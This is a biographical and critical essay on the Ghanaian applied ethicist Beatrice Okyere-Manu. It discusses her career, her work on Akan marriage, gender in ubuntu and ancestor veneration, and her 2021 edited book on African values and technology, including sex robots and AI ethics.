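# Beatrice Dedaa Okyere-Manu: Her Career and Work in African Applied Ethics

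## Her career and the ideas her work starts from

Beatrice Dedaa Okyere-Manu is a Ghanaian professor of applied ethics at the University of KwaZulu-Natal in Pietermaritzburg, South Africa. Applied ethics is the part of moral philosophy that examines particular practices, such as marriage customs or the use of a technology. She approaches it largely through African ethics, which draws on the values and thought of African societies, mostly sub-Saharan ones. Her subjects include gender, HIV and AIDS, the environment and technology. Between 2018 and 2024 she edited or co-edited four books, the first on indigenous and Western knowledge and the latest on African women thinkers. She has published both under her full name and as "Beatrice Okyere-Manu".

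### Education and posts

Her training is the least documented part of her public record. Most of the contributors to Okyere-Manu and Lushombo's *African Women's Liberating Philosophies, Theologies, and Ethics* (2024) list their degrees. Her co-editor, the theologian Léocadie Lushombo, lists a doctorate from Boston College and three master's degrees with their institutions, but Okyere-Manu's own entry lists none. *Professor Beatrice Okyere-Manu*, an undated profile by the animal-welfare charity Compassion in World Farming (CIWF), also lists no degrees. The notes on the three editors of her 2023 book on development, printed on the German book site Lesehits's page *Beatrice Okyere-Manu*, list doctorates for both of her colleagues but no degree for her.

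She was using the title "Dr" by 2020, when it appeared before her name on the title page of a thesis she had supervised. This suggests that she had a doctorate, but the awarding university, the date and the dissertation are undocumented, as are her earlier degrees and any study in Ghana.

The date of her move to Pietermaritzburg is also undocumented. Okyere-Manu was writing about religious groups in the city by 2015, when her fourteen-page chapter *HIV and AIDS as a Human Rights Challenge to Faith Communities* was published. It appeared in *Religion and Human Rights*, a collection by the Berlin scholars Charbonnier and Gräb that grew out of exchanges during the German-South African Year of Science in 2012 and 2013. The chapter doesn't establish that she was on the university's staff by then, because its library record names no post and an author can join a volume after the meetings behind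 it. It therefore can't date her arrival or her first appointment.

The record of Okyere-Manu's career is firmer from 2021. When Palgrave Macmillan published her *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* that spring, it described her as Senior Lecturer in Applied Ethics and Director of the Ethics Studies Department. The note that Lesehits prints with the 2023 book lists her as a professor. She seems to have become a professor between 2021 and 2023, though such notes can be months out of date. South African universities usually have the rank of associate professor between senior lecturer and professor, but it is unclear whether she held it.

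Okyere-Manu and Lushombo's 2024 book gives her two administrative titles, "Ethics Studies Coordinator" on the editors' page and "Programme Director for Applied Ethics" in the notes on contributors. These and the 2021 directorship, all from a span of about three years, may well be names for one job, running the university's ethics teaching, though no dated appointment confirms this. The evidence for a single job is that "Ethics Studies" was also the name of the degree for which her doctoral student submitted his thesis in 2020.

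She holds the post in the School of Religion, Philosophy and Classics, which offers master's and doctoral programmes. *School of Religion, Philosophy & Classics*, a page on the online philosophers' directory PhilPeople, lists 13 regular and 21 other faculty members. Their recent publications include work by David Spurrett on preferences and cognition, Monique Whitaker on technological bias, and Tosin Adeate on community and rights in African political thought. The page also lists a 2020 paper on ancestors in Akan thought that Okyere-Manu wrote with Stephen Nkansah Morgan.

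### Research interests

Three short lists of her interests differ slightly. Lesehits gives the fullest: HIV and AIDS, ethical issues affecting African women, African indigenous knowledge systems, the ethics of technology, and environmental ethics. In the 2024 book, Okyere-Manu and Lushombo list African ethics alongside applied ethics, and under applied ethics they name the environment, technology and African feminist ethics. CIWF lists only environmental ethics, the ethics of technology and African ethics.

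HIV and AIDS, the subject of her 2015 chapter, is missing from two of the three lists. This is only weak evidence that her focus changed, because authors trim such notes to suit the occasion, and an animal-welfare charity has little reason to mention work on HIV. Only technology and the environment appear in all three lists.

Both CIWF and the 2024 book credit her with "practical experience in community involvement". Neither names an organisation, a place or a date, so it is unclear what the experience was or how it bears on her writing.

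### Supervision and awards

According to CIWF, the university gave her its Staff Excellence Award in 2018 for being among the top ten supervisors, and another award in 2019 for being among the 30 most published researchers in Humanities. CIWF's profile doesn't make clear whether the first ranking covered the whole university or only Humanities, and it gives no criteria for either ranking. The 2019 award is evidence that she publishes a lot compared with her colleagues, but not evidence about the quality of her arguments.

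Her author notes name no students, but Morgan (2020) lists her as supervisor on the title page of his thesis, *The Place of African Animal Ethics within the Welfarist and Rightist Debate*. The thesis studies Akan beliefs about animals and the environment. Morgan begins his abstract by saying that Western scholars have developed animal ethics as a field and that two main schools have formed within it. Welfarists generally allow people to use animals as long as they limit the animals' suffering. Rightists hold that animals have rights that rule out much of that use, however gentle. Morgan asks where an African animal ethics would stand between them.

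The thesis came two years after the supervision award, so it cannot have been one of the completed theses that earned the award. There is no record of who wrote those theses.

Morgan went on to lecture at the University of Ghana and regularly collaborated with Okyere-Manu, co-writing the ancestors paper and co-editing the 2023 book. Okyere-Manu's relation to the book's third editor, Ovett Nwosimiri, is less clear. Nwosimiri took a doctorate in philosophy at the University of KwaZulu-Natal and lectured there in applied ethics, but the note that Lesehits prints doesn't name a supervisor. The record shows only that they were colleagues in the same field at the same university.

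### The ideas behind the work

An applied ethicist starts from something people do and asks whether they should continue, and on what terms. Development ethics, the subject of her 2023 book, is a branch of applied ethics that deals with the moral issues in social and economic change. Suppose a dam would bring electricity to a city but flood a village's farmland and graves. A general theory may establish that everyone's interests count, but the applied ethicist still has to work out what the city owes the villagers, who has the authority to decide, and how much weight to give the graves.

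African ethics draws on proverbs, rituals and family customs as well as philosophical texts. A custom is good evidence of what a community values, but the community may be wrong, and some of its members may have had no say. Anyone who argues from a custom therefore needs a further reason to think the value behind it is sound.

**Communitarian personhood** is the view that one becomes a person in the full moral sense through relations with a community. It depends on separating two meanings of "person". A newborn is already a person in the sense of being human, but becomes one in the moral sense gradually, while growing into the duties of a relative and neighbour. Akan speakers can say of a cruel or selfish adult that he "is not a person" (*onnye onipa*), meaning that he has fallen short of personhood in the moral sense, though he is still human.

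Philosophers disagree about how far personhood depends on the community. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the community priority over the individual and treated personhood as an achievement that people can fall short of. Kwame Gyekye, a Ghanaian, thought this went too far. He argued that people are social by nature but also have reason and choice of their own, and hence rights that the community must respect. If someone refuses a customary duty, the refusal itself counts against their standing as a person on Menkiti's view, whereas Gyekye allows that they may be right to refuse. In Okyere-Manu's own school, Adeate has tested the claim that individual rights are compatible with communitarianism, in papers listed on PhilPeople.

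**Ubuntu** is a southern African ethic of humanity towards others. People often sum it up in the Zulu maxim *Umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu*, "a person is a person through other persons", where *umuntu* means "person". The maxim can look close to a tautology in English, but it uses "person" in two senses. It means that a human being becomes a moral person through other people. A family that takes in a dead neighbour's child, with no legal duty to do so, acts in the spirit of ubuntu. The child gains a home and, according to the maxim, the adults become more fully persons.

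Bernard Matolino and Wenceslaus Kwindingwi argued in 2013 that ubuntu suited small, close-knit communities and could not serve as an ethic for present-day South Africa. Adeate extended their scepticism in a 2022 article. Defenders can answer that the setting in which an ethic arose does not determine whether it is true. That reply is fair, but they still have to show what ubuntu requires of people who live among strangers.

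Several of Okyere-Manu's papers are about Akan customs and moral thought. The **Akan** are a group of related peoples, mainly in Ghana, among them the Asante and the Fante. Most Akan peoples trace descent through the mother, so a child belongs to her lineage, and by custom a man's property could pass to his sister's son ahead of his own.

Okyere-Manu teaches in the Zulu-speaking region, some 5,000 kilometres from Ghana, so a writer who moves between Akan custom and ubuntu has to show that the two traditions agree on the point in question. Both tie moral standing to community, but they may still disagree about marriage, inheritance or the dead. The strength of a general claim about "African values" therefore depends on how well the writer has compared the traditions.

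**Indigenous knowledge systems** are the knowledge, customs and moral rules that a community has itself developed and handed down. In these systems, knowledge about the world is often tied to beliefs about what is right. On parts of Ghana's coast, for example, fishing communities keep their boats ashore on Tuesdays out of respect for the sea's deity. A marine biologist might approve of the rule for a different reason, that it gives the fish a day's rest. The difference can matter. If a survey found that the day ashore did nothing for the fish, the biologist would no longer have a reason to support the rule, but worshippers would still follow it.

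## Marriage, personhood and ancestors: her writing from 2015 to 2020

In 2015 Okyere-Manu wrote about the rites Akan families perform when their children marry, another custom in which practical knowledge and morality are hard to separate.

### Cohabitation among the Akan

In *Cohabitation in Akan Culture of Ghana* (2015), she examines couples who live together without a formal marriage. She judges the practice by consequentialism, the theory that an act or custom is right or wrong because of its results. She argues that the rites leading to an Akan marriage unite the couple and protect both partners. In her view, couples who move in together without these rites lack that unity and protection, and as their number grows, marriage slowly loses its meaning in the wider community. She concludes that Akan society should preserve some of the values behind the rites.

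A marriage negotiated by two families protects the wife if her husband deserts her, because relatives on both sides can call him to account. A woman who moved in with a man informally may have nobody with the standing to intervene.

Okyere-Manu's subtitle presents cohabitation as a challenge to the "gatekeepers" of the Akan indigenous knowledge system. The word fits the family heads, elders and chiefs who hand down the marriage rites and judge whether a couple has performed them. She asks for "critical engagement" in preserving some of the values, which leaves room to drop others. The cost of marriage is an obvious place to begin, because she reports that brides' families now make heavy financial demands on young men. Excessive demands may push daughters into cohabitation, which their families deplore.

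A consequentialist who objects to cohabitation has to show that it turns out worse than the alternatives. In interviews for *Cohabitation and Its Consequences in Ghana*, cohabiting couples in Accra described pressure from families, churches, friends and neighbours to marry or separate. The researchers also found violence between partners and poor relationships. But interviews with cohabiting couples can't show whether the same people would have fared better married. Some of the harm also comes from other people's disapproval and would end if they stopped disapproving.

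Okyere-Manu's argument also needs a line between married and unmarried couples. According to *Defining Cohabitation in the Ghanaian Context* (2023), a chapter on the Asante, that line is unclear because traditional practices and several overlapping bodies of marriage law allow people to judge the same union differently. If a couple's families have exchanged the first gifts but not finished the rites, her mother might consider them married while his uncle considers them to be cohabiting. Okyere-Manu's argument can still hold in such cases if protection comes in degrees, but the gatekeepers would then have to decide how much ceremony a couple needs.

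The law could also protect women. African customary law doesn't recognise cohabitation as a valid form of family, and *African Feminism and the Recognition of Cohabitation Under Customary Law* describes how this leaves many Black women without legal protection for their property. It proposes using African feminism to close gaps in the law, including those that arise from disputes over bride wealth, the payment a groom's side makes to the bride's family. If legal recognition protected women as well as the rites do, protection would no longer be a reason to prefer the rites. Okyere-Manu would have to rely on the unity they create, or on the value of the tradition itself, which is harder to defend by pointing to its results.

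She returned to indigenous knowledge as a co-editor of *Intersecting African Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Western Knowledge Systems* (2018). That year she also published a paper that was much more critical of custom.

### Who counts as *umuntu*?

That paper was Okyere-Manu and Konyana (2018), *Who is umuntu in Umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu?* It is about polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, among the Ndau, a people of south-eastern Zimbabwe and neighbouring Mozambique. Elias Konyana worked in a philosophy and religious studies department in Zimbabwe. His 2016 doctoral thesis at the University of KwaZulu-Natal examined how Zimbabwe's Domestic Violence Act interacts with Ndau beliefs and customs. The 2018 paper also cites research on women and HIV in Zimbabwe, including a thesis on Chipinge, a district where many Ndau live, so it has some connection with Okyere-Manu's earlier work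 on HIV and AIDS.

They were joining a dispute that had started in her own school. Gyekye and another Ghanaian philosopher, Kwasi Wiredu, held that personhood is gender-neutral. Oyowe and Yurkivska (2014), in *Can a communitarian concept of African personhood be both relational and gender-neutral?*, answered that it can't be neutral if people acquire it through their relations with others. Nyirenda (2024), in *Personhood and Gender in a Traditional African Community*, rejects their view but reconstructs it fairly, roughly as follows:

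1. A person is someone with a position in a set of social relations.
2. Nobody can hold such a position without duties, roles and a status.
3. The rituals and rules that turn a human being into a person differ for men and women.
4. The norms by which a community judges someone's conduct as a person also differ for men and women.
5. Personhood is therefore gendered.

Their example comes from Ifi Amadiume, who studied the Igbo of Nigeria. A girl grows up to be a daughter, a wife, a mother and finally a matron, and nobody can assess her as a person apart from those roles. Amadiume herself thought gender in such societies was fluid. An Igbo daughter could take a son's place as heir, and a woman could marry another woman and become her "husband". Oyowe and Yurkivska weren't convinced. They argued that the women gained these privileges only by taking a man's position, which was still a male one.

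Okyere-Manu and Konyana accept that personhood is gendered and ask who *umuntu* then is. They claim that *umuntu* means someone whose interests the community upholds and who can determine their own interests, and that this concept has perpetuated customs that harm women and girls in most rural African communities. They conclude that *umuntu* in the maxim is male.

Their wording leaves some doubt about whether a person has to meet both conditions or only one, but their argument that *umuntu* is a male term requires both. A community may look after the interests of a respected mother of sons even though other people decide what those interests are. If one condition were enough, she would count as *umuntu*, and the word would not be male.

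Polygyny is a good test of the two conditions. In a hypothetical case, a husband wants a second wife. The community regards more children, more farm labour and higher standing as proper things for a man to want, and he decides for himself whether to pursue them. His first wife stands to lose part of the household's income and land, and if custom doesn't require her consent, she can object but can't prevent the marriage. The second wife may be a girl whose father agreed to the match, or a woman too poor to refuse it. The husband meets both conditions and neither wife does. The paper's conclusion also depends on the assumptions that marriage is typical of community life and that men are the ones who meet both conditions in the rest of it.

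On this reading, the maxim has the unpleasant implication that a husband becomes a person partly through wives who bear his children and work his fields but do not become persons in the same sense.

The claim must be about who achieves personhood in the moral sense, because Zulu nouns are not masculine or feminine and *umuntu* applies equally to women and men. The evidence for it must therefore come from how communities treat people. The example causes some difficulty because the maxim is Zulu and the marriages are Ndau. The Ndau speak a language close to Shona, whose speakers call the corresponding ethic *hunhu*. The Zulu and the Ndau may well share the idea, but Ndau marriages are primarily evidence about the Ndau version.

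### Is the concept male, or only the practice?

Okyere-Manu and Konyana acknowledge that some scholars might object to their claims, but say they won't address the objections. The gender-neutral side's best reply comes from philosophers answering Oyowe and Yurkivska. As Nyirenda recounts, Rianna Oelofsen argued in 2018 that the inequalities are failures of practice. Ubuntu values relationships, and a good relationship requires both people to count equally, so a community that subordinates women is violating its own ethic. Motsamai Molefe suggested in 2019 that critics had confused the idea of personhood with the way male-centred societies apply it.

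This reply lets the first wife quote the maxim against her husband and argue that he won't become a better person by treating her as less than a person. If *umuntu* simply meant a man, she would be misusing the word, and she plainly isn't. A country that declares all citizens equal but denies women the vote has a sound principle and a bad practice. The same could be true of a community that honours ubuntu and permits polygyny on unfair terms.

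How far the reply succeeds depends on what makes someone a person. Gyekye ties personhood to capacities such as reason, which people have regardless of what their community thinks. On his view, a community can be wrong about who is a person, and the harm to Ndau women would be evidence of such a mistake. Menkiti holds that the community confers personhood through its rites and duties. If a community gives full standing only to men, his view makes it much harder to say what the community has got wrong, and the concept of personhood can't easily be separated from the practice. Okyere-Manu and Konyana therefore have a strong case against a view like Menkiti's but a weak one against Gyekye's, although Gyekye is one of the two philosophers they name as treating personhood as gender-neutral.

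Their first condition is also open to an objection that Thaddeus Metz makes to a later reading of Menkiti. In *Why Personhood Is Not So Social* (2024), Metz finds it implausible that other people's recognition makes someone a person. In his view, so far as community matters, personhood depends on whether one has lived up to the moral norms for how people treat each other. By that standard, a wife who helps to raise her co-wives' children may be more fully a person than her husband, even if the elders uphold only his interests.

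Nyirenda instead denies the third step of Oyowe and Yurkivska's argument, holding that age mattered more than gender in organising traditional communities. A young man owed respect to an older woman, which would make no sense if men always ranked higher. Puberty rites did separate boys from girls, but Nyirenda thinks this was to teach each sex about its part in having children.

Even if Nyirenda is right about age, a ranking by age would usually still place a wife in a polygynous marriage below her husband, since Nyirenda notes that husbands tended to be older than their wives. The defence also covers only precolonial societies. Okyere-Manu and Konyana are writing about present-day societies, and Nyirenda grants that the critics' arguments would have merit for modern ones.

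Their second claim is causal and needs separate evidence. Polygyny exists in many societies that have no such maxim, and poverty, land and inheritance give people reasons to enter it. The concept might still help sustain the custom, for instance if elders tell an unhappy wife that a real person puts the family first. The best evidence would be testimony from Ndau families about what they say to wives who object.

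Other critics share their suspicion of the gender-neutral view. In *Menkiti's normative communitarian conception of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer*, Manzini (2018) argues that Menkiti's account also marginalises disabled and queer people and that philosophers should reject it. One of Manzini's examples is the runner Caster Semenya. If puberty rites separate males from females, an intersex person may have no place in either group, and so no route to full personhood. In *Recasting the ontological foundation of ubuntu*, Sanni and Ofana (2021) argue that ubuntu promotes togetherness but falls short on gender-based violence in South Africa.

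Oyowe has since moved some way towards Menkiti. Ikuenobe, in *Communal Social Architecture, Individual Capacities, and Menkiti's Personhood*, quotes Oyowe's self-description, from a later book, as "a repentant critic". Oyowe still sees merit in the charge that Menkiti's idea of personhood is unfairly gendered, but now believes Menkiti's account has the resources to deal with it. Ikuenobe thinks Oyowe underrates those resources. Okyere-Manu and Konyana started from the view that personhood is gendered, so they would now have to answer Oyowe, one of the philosophers who first argued for it.

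### Becoming an Akan ancestor

Two years later Okyere-Manu wrote about the Akan again, this time more approvingly. In *The Belief in and Veneration of Ancestors in Akan Traditional Thought*, Morgan and Okyere-Manu (2020) look for values in the belief that could improve people's lives today. They relied on published accounts, mostly by African scholars, and did no fieldwork.

Morgan and Okyere-Manu describe an Akan order of beings with God at the top, followed by lesser gods and the spirits of ancestors, then human beings, then animals, plants and objects. An ancestor watches over one family or clan, though a former ruler's concern may extend to a whole town or kingdom. Morgan and Okyere-Manu insist that the Akan venerate their ancestors, much as they respect living elders, rather than worship them. Following Gyekye, they hold that the good in Akan thought is whatever serves the community's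 welfare, and that ancestors enforce existing rules but don't decide what is right.

Most of the conditions they list for becoming an ancestor come from N. K. Dzobo and Peter Sarpong. A person must have married, had children, enjoyed good health and died naturally in old age. Among the Asante, marriage matters so much that a married teenager is considered an adult and an unmarried sixty-year-old is not. Leprosy, epilepsy, blindness and madness disqualify a person because people took them to be curses for wrongdoing. Suicide, drowning and death in a road accident also disqualify a person.

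Character matters too. Thieves, adulterers, heavy drinkers and people known for insulting others in public can't become ancestors. Candidates should be hardworking, truthful, merciful and able to keep a secret. They need not be rich, but those who are should be generous.

The rule about marriage and children has two exceptions. Someone who bravely defended the community may qualify without either. An unmarried young man who becomes chief also counts as an adult, partly because of his "stool wives", women permanently attached to the stool, or seat of office, as ceremonial wives of whoever occupies it. Morgan and Okyere-Manu explain how this arrangement helps the chief to qualify but, surprisingly after the 2018 paper, don't discuss what it means for the women.

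The standard is meant to guide conduct in three ways. People want to become ancestors, both for the honour and to keep helping their families. They also hope the ancestors will admit them to the spirit world after death. Those who care about neither may still fear punishment in this life, such as a strange illness or an accident. The authors argue that all three motives favour conduct that serves the community, so the belief can promote human well-being.

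This argument depends on people holding the belief, and Morgan and Okyere-Manu concede that reverence for ancestors is declining as Christianity, Islam and reliance on science spread. They reply that the values are not outdated. That may be true of honesty and generosity, but someone who no longer believes in ancestral punishment has lost one of the three motives and probably the other two. The argument then leaves only a list of virtues that people could accept without any view about ancestors.

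The conditions that depend on luck are harder to defend, and the authors partly reinterpret them. They suggest the rule about marriage and children should prompt people to do what they can for humanity and its survival, and they treat the rules about health and death as encouragement to live healthily and avoid needless risks. This reading works for a reckless driver but not for someone with epilepsy, who can't qualify by trying harder. The authors also report the belief that certain diseases are curses for immorality without challenging it, although Okyere-Manu had written about HIV as a human-rights issue for faith communities only five years earlier.

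In *Relating to the Whole Community in Akan and East Asian Ancestral Traditions*, Thurston (2022) takes much of her account of Akan beliefs from their paper. She compares these beliefs with Chinese and Korean traditions and finds a similar concern with a good and fortunate life. Korean tradition, for example, distinguishes ancestors, who lived a full life and left descendants, from ghosts, who died too early and trouble the living. In Chinese thought, the duty to care for parents and honour forebears serves the peace of the state as well as the family.

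Thurston agrees with Morgan and Okyere-Manu that belief in ancestors can support a humanist ethic, but she worries about people who are childless, abandoned, mentally immature or killed by an act of nature. Her worry is serious because, in the account of Wiredu's view that she quotes, becoming an ancestor completes the process of becoming a person, so someone whom the community bars from ancestorhood for being childless has also fallen short as a person. Thurston would put more weight on generativity, roughly the care people give to those who come after them. A childless aunt who brought up her sister's children could meet that standard, though she would fail the one that Morgan and Okyere-Manu describe.

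## African values and technology: the 2021 book and her chapter on sex robots

Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021) argues that some technologies have benefited Africans but conflict with African ethical values because their makers designed them in and for a different setting.

Foreign design could cause some of these conflicts. A company that designs a phone for one owner with one password, for example, has probably not thought about households that share a phone. But foreign design can't explain every conflict, since a sex robot built in Nigeria would raise much the same moral questions as one built in the United States. The contributors therefore have to show which value each technology threatens and why that value deserves protection.

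### The sixteen chapters

Her introduction is titled "Charting an African Perspective of Technological Innovation". The publisher says the book aims to chart technological developments from an African ethical perspective for readers interested in technology and African values.

The other fifteen chapters of Okyere-Manu's book form six parts. Munamato Chemhuru and Malesela John Lamola open with Africa's place in the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", a popular name for the current wave of AI, robotics and connected devices. Three chapters on values and technology follow, then two on sex robots. The part on human relationships includes chapters on teenagers' lives online and group communication on social media. The bioethics chapters cover assisted reproduction and techniques for choosing a child's sex, and the book ends with religion, including Zimbabwe's mainline churches.

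Some of the contributors were close colleagues of Okyere-Manu, including Konyana, who wrote about social media groups, Morgan and Nwosimiri. The contributors did not share a moral theory. The subtitle of Konyana's chapter includes the phrase "African, Utilitarian Perspective", while Thaddeus Metz argues in the same book that African values count against utilitarianism. Matolino, the critic of ubuntu, wrote on values and technological development.

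Ezra Chitando, a historian of religion at the University of Zimbabwe, praised the contributors for this diversity. Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, who led an AI ethics group at the Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research, thought such work would help African voices be heard in the global discussion of new technologies. The publisher chose to print both endorsements, so they are weak evidence of how sound the arguments are.

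### Sex robots and indigenous sexual ethics

In her own chapter, *Shifting Intimate Sexual Relations from Humans to Machines*, Okyere-Manu begins with the new experiences that AI, robotics and computers make possible. Africa produces few of these technologies but enthusiastically consumes most of them. Some, such as the smartphone, have done much good. Others, such as the sex robot, raise ethical and cultural questions. She thinks sexual relations are slowly but surely shifting from humans to such machines. Since indigenous Africans are conservative about sex, she asks which features of their culture the robots might compromise.

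*Sex Robots and the Objectification of the Human Body* (Ugar, 2023), the fullest published response to her chapter, describes the norms she has in mind. Under these norms, sex is private, should happen between two consenting human adults, and is primarily for having children. The privacy extends to speech, so people don't name the sexual parts of the body in public, and they use metaphors if they have to discuss sex. According to Ugar, Okyere-Manu sees a dilemma for Africans, who live in the same connected world as everyone else and want to use its technologies, but whose cultural values conflict with using sex robots.

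Ugar uses the philosopher John Danaher's definition of a sex robot as a machine that looks human, moves and behaves like a human, and has enough AI to process information about its surroundings. Such a machine can neither consent nor conceive, so sex with it falls outside the norms about partners and procreation. The threat to privacy is less obvious, because someone can use a robot behind a closed door. But Ugar imagines a parent having to explain the robot to a twelve-year-old, which suggests that it threatens privacy because nobody can explain its purpose without talking about sex.

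Okyere-Manu's claim that sexual relations are already shifting needs support from figures on sales or use, and the robots' prices make it less plausible. Ugar reports that one version of Roxxxy, first shown in Las Vegas in 2010, cost $2,995 and another cost $9,995. Ugar nonetheless argues that a few rich Africans could afford a robot and that people returning from abroad could bring one home. This makes it likely that some robots will reach Africa, but not that they will change how most people there live.

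### Ugar's response

Ugar agrees with Okyere-Manu about the norms. She and Herbert Moyo, who wrote the book's other chapter on sex robots, discuss how the robots affect African ideas of sex, but Ugar thinks they left out a more basic issue, which is how the robots affect the idea of a human being. In many African accounts, a person has dignity because of a vital force that comes from God, or because of the capacity to live in community with others. Ugar argues that making a human-looking object solely for sexual use treats the human body as an object for sexual use. The problem is worse if a buyer orders a robot that resembles a real person.

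Ugar also fears that users will come to see other people as they see the robot, but concedes that the paper has no evidence for this. Without that evidence, the argument depends on what the robot expresses about human beings. Some people will find that enough to condemn the robot, but others will find it no more disrespectful than a nude statue.

Defenders of sex robots say the machines could help people who have no partner because of disability or because others find them unattractive. Ugar answers that sex is acceptable only when affection can be mutual, and robots can't return it. Yet Ugar tolerates sex toys that don't look human, which can't return affection either. The argument therefore has to depend on the robots' human appearance, and the requirement of mutual affection adds little to it.

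Ugar also disagrees with Okyere-Manu about procreation. Her account makes children the primary purpose of sex, and Ugar believes African thinking should change on this point because it values only heterosexual relationships. The norm also counts against couples who are infertile or past childbearing age, much as the Akan conditions for ancestorhood count against the childless.

### Customs that differ and customs that may be wrong

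Okyere-Manu writes about indigenous African people in general, but African societies differ in their sexual and family customs, as Igbo marriages between women show. In Okyere-Manu's book, Metz offers a way to keep the general label. He calls a value "African" if it has long been widespread among sub-Saharan peoples and is uncommon in many other places, even if some Africans don't hold it and some people elsewhere do.

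This definition makes it reasonable to speak of African values, but it doesn't show what any particular society believes. It also fits some of her norms badly. Ugar acknowledges that Europeans, Americans and Asians treat sex as private too, which makes privacy a doubtful example of a distinctively African value. Segun (2024), in *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?*, finds two primary values common to nearly all published versions of sub-Saharan ethics. But agreement on values as broad as community and dignity would not settle whether sex is mainly for having children. Moyo's chapter avoids much of this difficulty by discussing only one people, the Ndebele.

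Philosophers who start from the same tradition can also reach different conclusions about robots. In *The Moral Standing of Social Robots*, Jecker, Atuire and Ajei (2022) use ubuntu to argue that Klara, the robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, has moral standing because of her relationships and helpful character. A second fictional robot, Adam, is sentient and rational but has no close ties to particular people, so he is not a person in the African sense. Today's sex robots are nothing like Klara, but if relationships are what matter, a future robot could gain a place in the community that it could not have under Okyere-Manu's rule about two human adults.

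The other difficulty is that a custom may be wrong, which Okyere-Manu can hardly dispute after her 2018 paper on polygyny. Metz makes the same point against relativism, the view that whatever most people in a society believe is right for that society. He says that most Americans in the nineteenth century were wrong about slavery. He draws on African thought because a long-standing tradition probably contains some insight.

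It is hard to justify applying the rule about two consenting adults to robots. The obvious reason for the rule is to protect people from abuse, and a machine with no inner life has nothing to protect, so someone who uses a robot breaks the letter of the rule without harming anyone it is meant to protect. The procreation norm is no better as a basis, for the reasons Ugar gives.

*Ethical concerns with replacing human relations with humanoid robots* (2022) offers a more promising argument, also based on ubuntu. According to the paper, people become fully human through relationships of equality, solidarity and reciprocity, which they can't have with a robot. Treating robots as human is therefore a moral concern if it crowds out relationships with people. This argument doesn't depend on any sexual custom. It gives less reason to object to someone who owns a robot and also has a full family life,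 but it would apply to a lonely person who talked to a robot all day and never had sex with it.

Okyere-Manu asks which features of culture the robots might compromise. Both objections are weaker against this question than they would be against a verdict condemning the robots, because a society can learn that a machine threatens one of its norms and then decide that the norm should change.

### Metz on AI and utility

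The only chapter with AI in its title is Metz's *African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility*. Metz asks how people should program self-driving cars, care robots and automated weapons. He says the dominant answer is utilitarian, meaning that the machine should do whatever is likely to produce the most well-being and the least suffering in the long run, counting everyone equally. The rule looks rational and fair, and programmers like it because they can express it in numbers.

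Metz raises four objections:

1. **Dignity.** A self-driving car has two badly injured passengers, and it can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Utilitarianism favours saving two lives at the cost of one. Metz answers that the pedestrian has a right to life.
2. **Group rights.** A foreign power enslaves a small African people to mine minerals, and the gains to millions outweigh the suffering of a few. A utilitarian weapon would side with the oppressor, when it should help the people resist.
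3. **Family first.** In an emergency, a household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor. A utilitarian robot might prefer the visitor if the mother were old and sick.
4. **Self-sacrifice.** A mother may give her hungry son the only food even if she would benefit from it more. Utilitarianism forbids this. By the same reasoning, she should be free to set a care robot to save her child before herself in a fire.

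A utilitarian could accept some of these conclusions for different reasons. Families that look after their own may make a society happier overall, and if so, a general rule of putting family first would pass the utilitarian test. Metz sets aside this version of the theory, rule-utilitarianism, because it has had much less influence on AI. His objection about group rights is harder to answer this way, since he stipulates that oppression produces the greater total good.

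Putting family first also raises a problem outside the home. Metz thinks a doctor would be wrong to let a long-standing patient's nursing robot go to another doctor's patient whose needs are only slightly greater. But if both patients are long-standing and the ward has only one robot, their claims to it are equally good and the hospital needs an impartial rule. Metz himself says that officials who favoured their own families with public resources would act unjustly.

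Metz's chapter also bears on Okyere-Manu's earlier work. In 2015 she judged cohabitation by its consequences, and Metz believes his objections apply to other theories that judge acts by their total results and count everyone impartially. She could avoid these objections by giving a couple's own families special weight, but she would then need to explain why they deserve it.

She has no known paper, talk or interview devoted to AI. In her 2021 chapter, she treats AI as one of several technologies that make new experiences possible, and she examines sex robots in particular.

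### Ubuntu as a guide for AI

Since the book appeared, ubuntu has become a common reference in writing on AI ethics. Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) welcomes the attention to African thought and notes that writers often present ubuntu as an alternative to individualism. Yilma (2025), however, argues in *Ethics of AI in Africa* that ubuntu doesn't yet provide a clear, coherent and practicable framework.

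Yilma first argues that ubuntu's principles are too vague. Writers list values such as solidarity, harmony, hospitality and consensus, but these also need defining, and there is little evidence that solidarity and consensus are specifically African. It is also unclear how a software developer should apply ubuntu's central maxim. Finally, ubuntu belongs mainly to southern Africa, and Yilma doubts that it has much influence even there. South Africa's interim constitution of 1993 mentioned it, but the current one does not.

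Yilma then examines the AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda. Only Benin's contains values close to ubuntu, such as peace and solidarity, though it doesn't use the word. The African Union's 2024 strategy says future guidelines should "respect" values such as ubuntu but doesn't explain how.

The strategies are better evidence about governments than about ubuntu. Yilma notes that ministries for digital affairs led much of the drafting and that several strategies used international guidelines as their model. The drafters could have ignored an African ethic even if it were perfectly clear. The charge that ubuntu is vague is stronger, although a programmer can also do very little with "fairness" until someone says what counts as fair.

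Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, come closest to the practical guidance that Yilma finds missing. They treat trust in AI as a relationship built over time, whereas existing frameworks treat it as a property that an auditor can certify. From ubuntu they derive four principles, including communitarianism and respect for others, all centred on long-term collaboration with communities. They show how developers could apply these principles in healthcare and education. Developers would involve communities throughout a system's life and record whom they consulted and how they built those people's values into it. Training a model on personal data taken from the internet without consent would violate respect for persons.

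This gives developers something they can act on. Amugongo and colleagues concede that their principles may overlap with existing ones, and consent is a familiar requirement in research ethics. The principles might therefore not satisfy Yilma, who is looking for values unique to African communities. But Yilma is concerned about the injustice of experts discounting African knowledge because of where it comes from. Experts can correct that by taking African sources seriously, even when those sources agree with others.

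Consultation doesn't settle what to do when members of a community disagree. If developers ask village elders how a clinic's AI system should share a woman's records, the elders may favour telling her husband when she would not. Okyere-Manu and Konyana argue that *umuntu* is male, so even a clearer version of ubuntu could be unfair to women in such cases.

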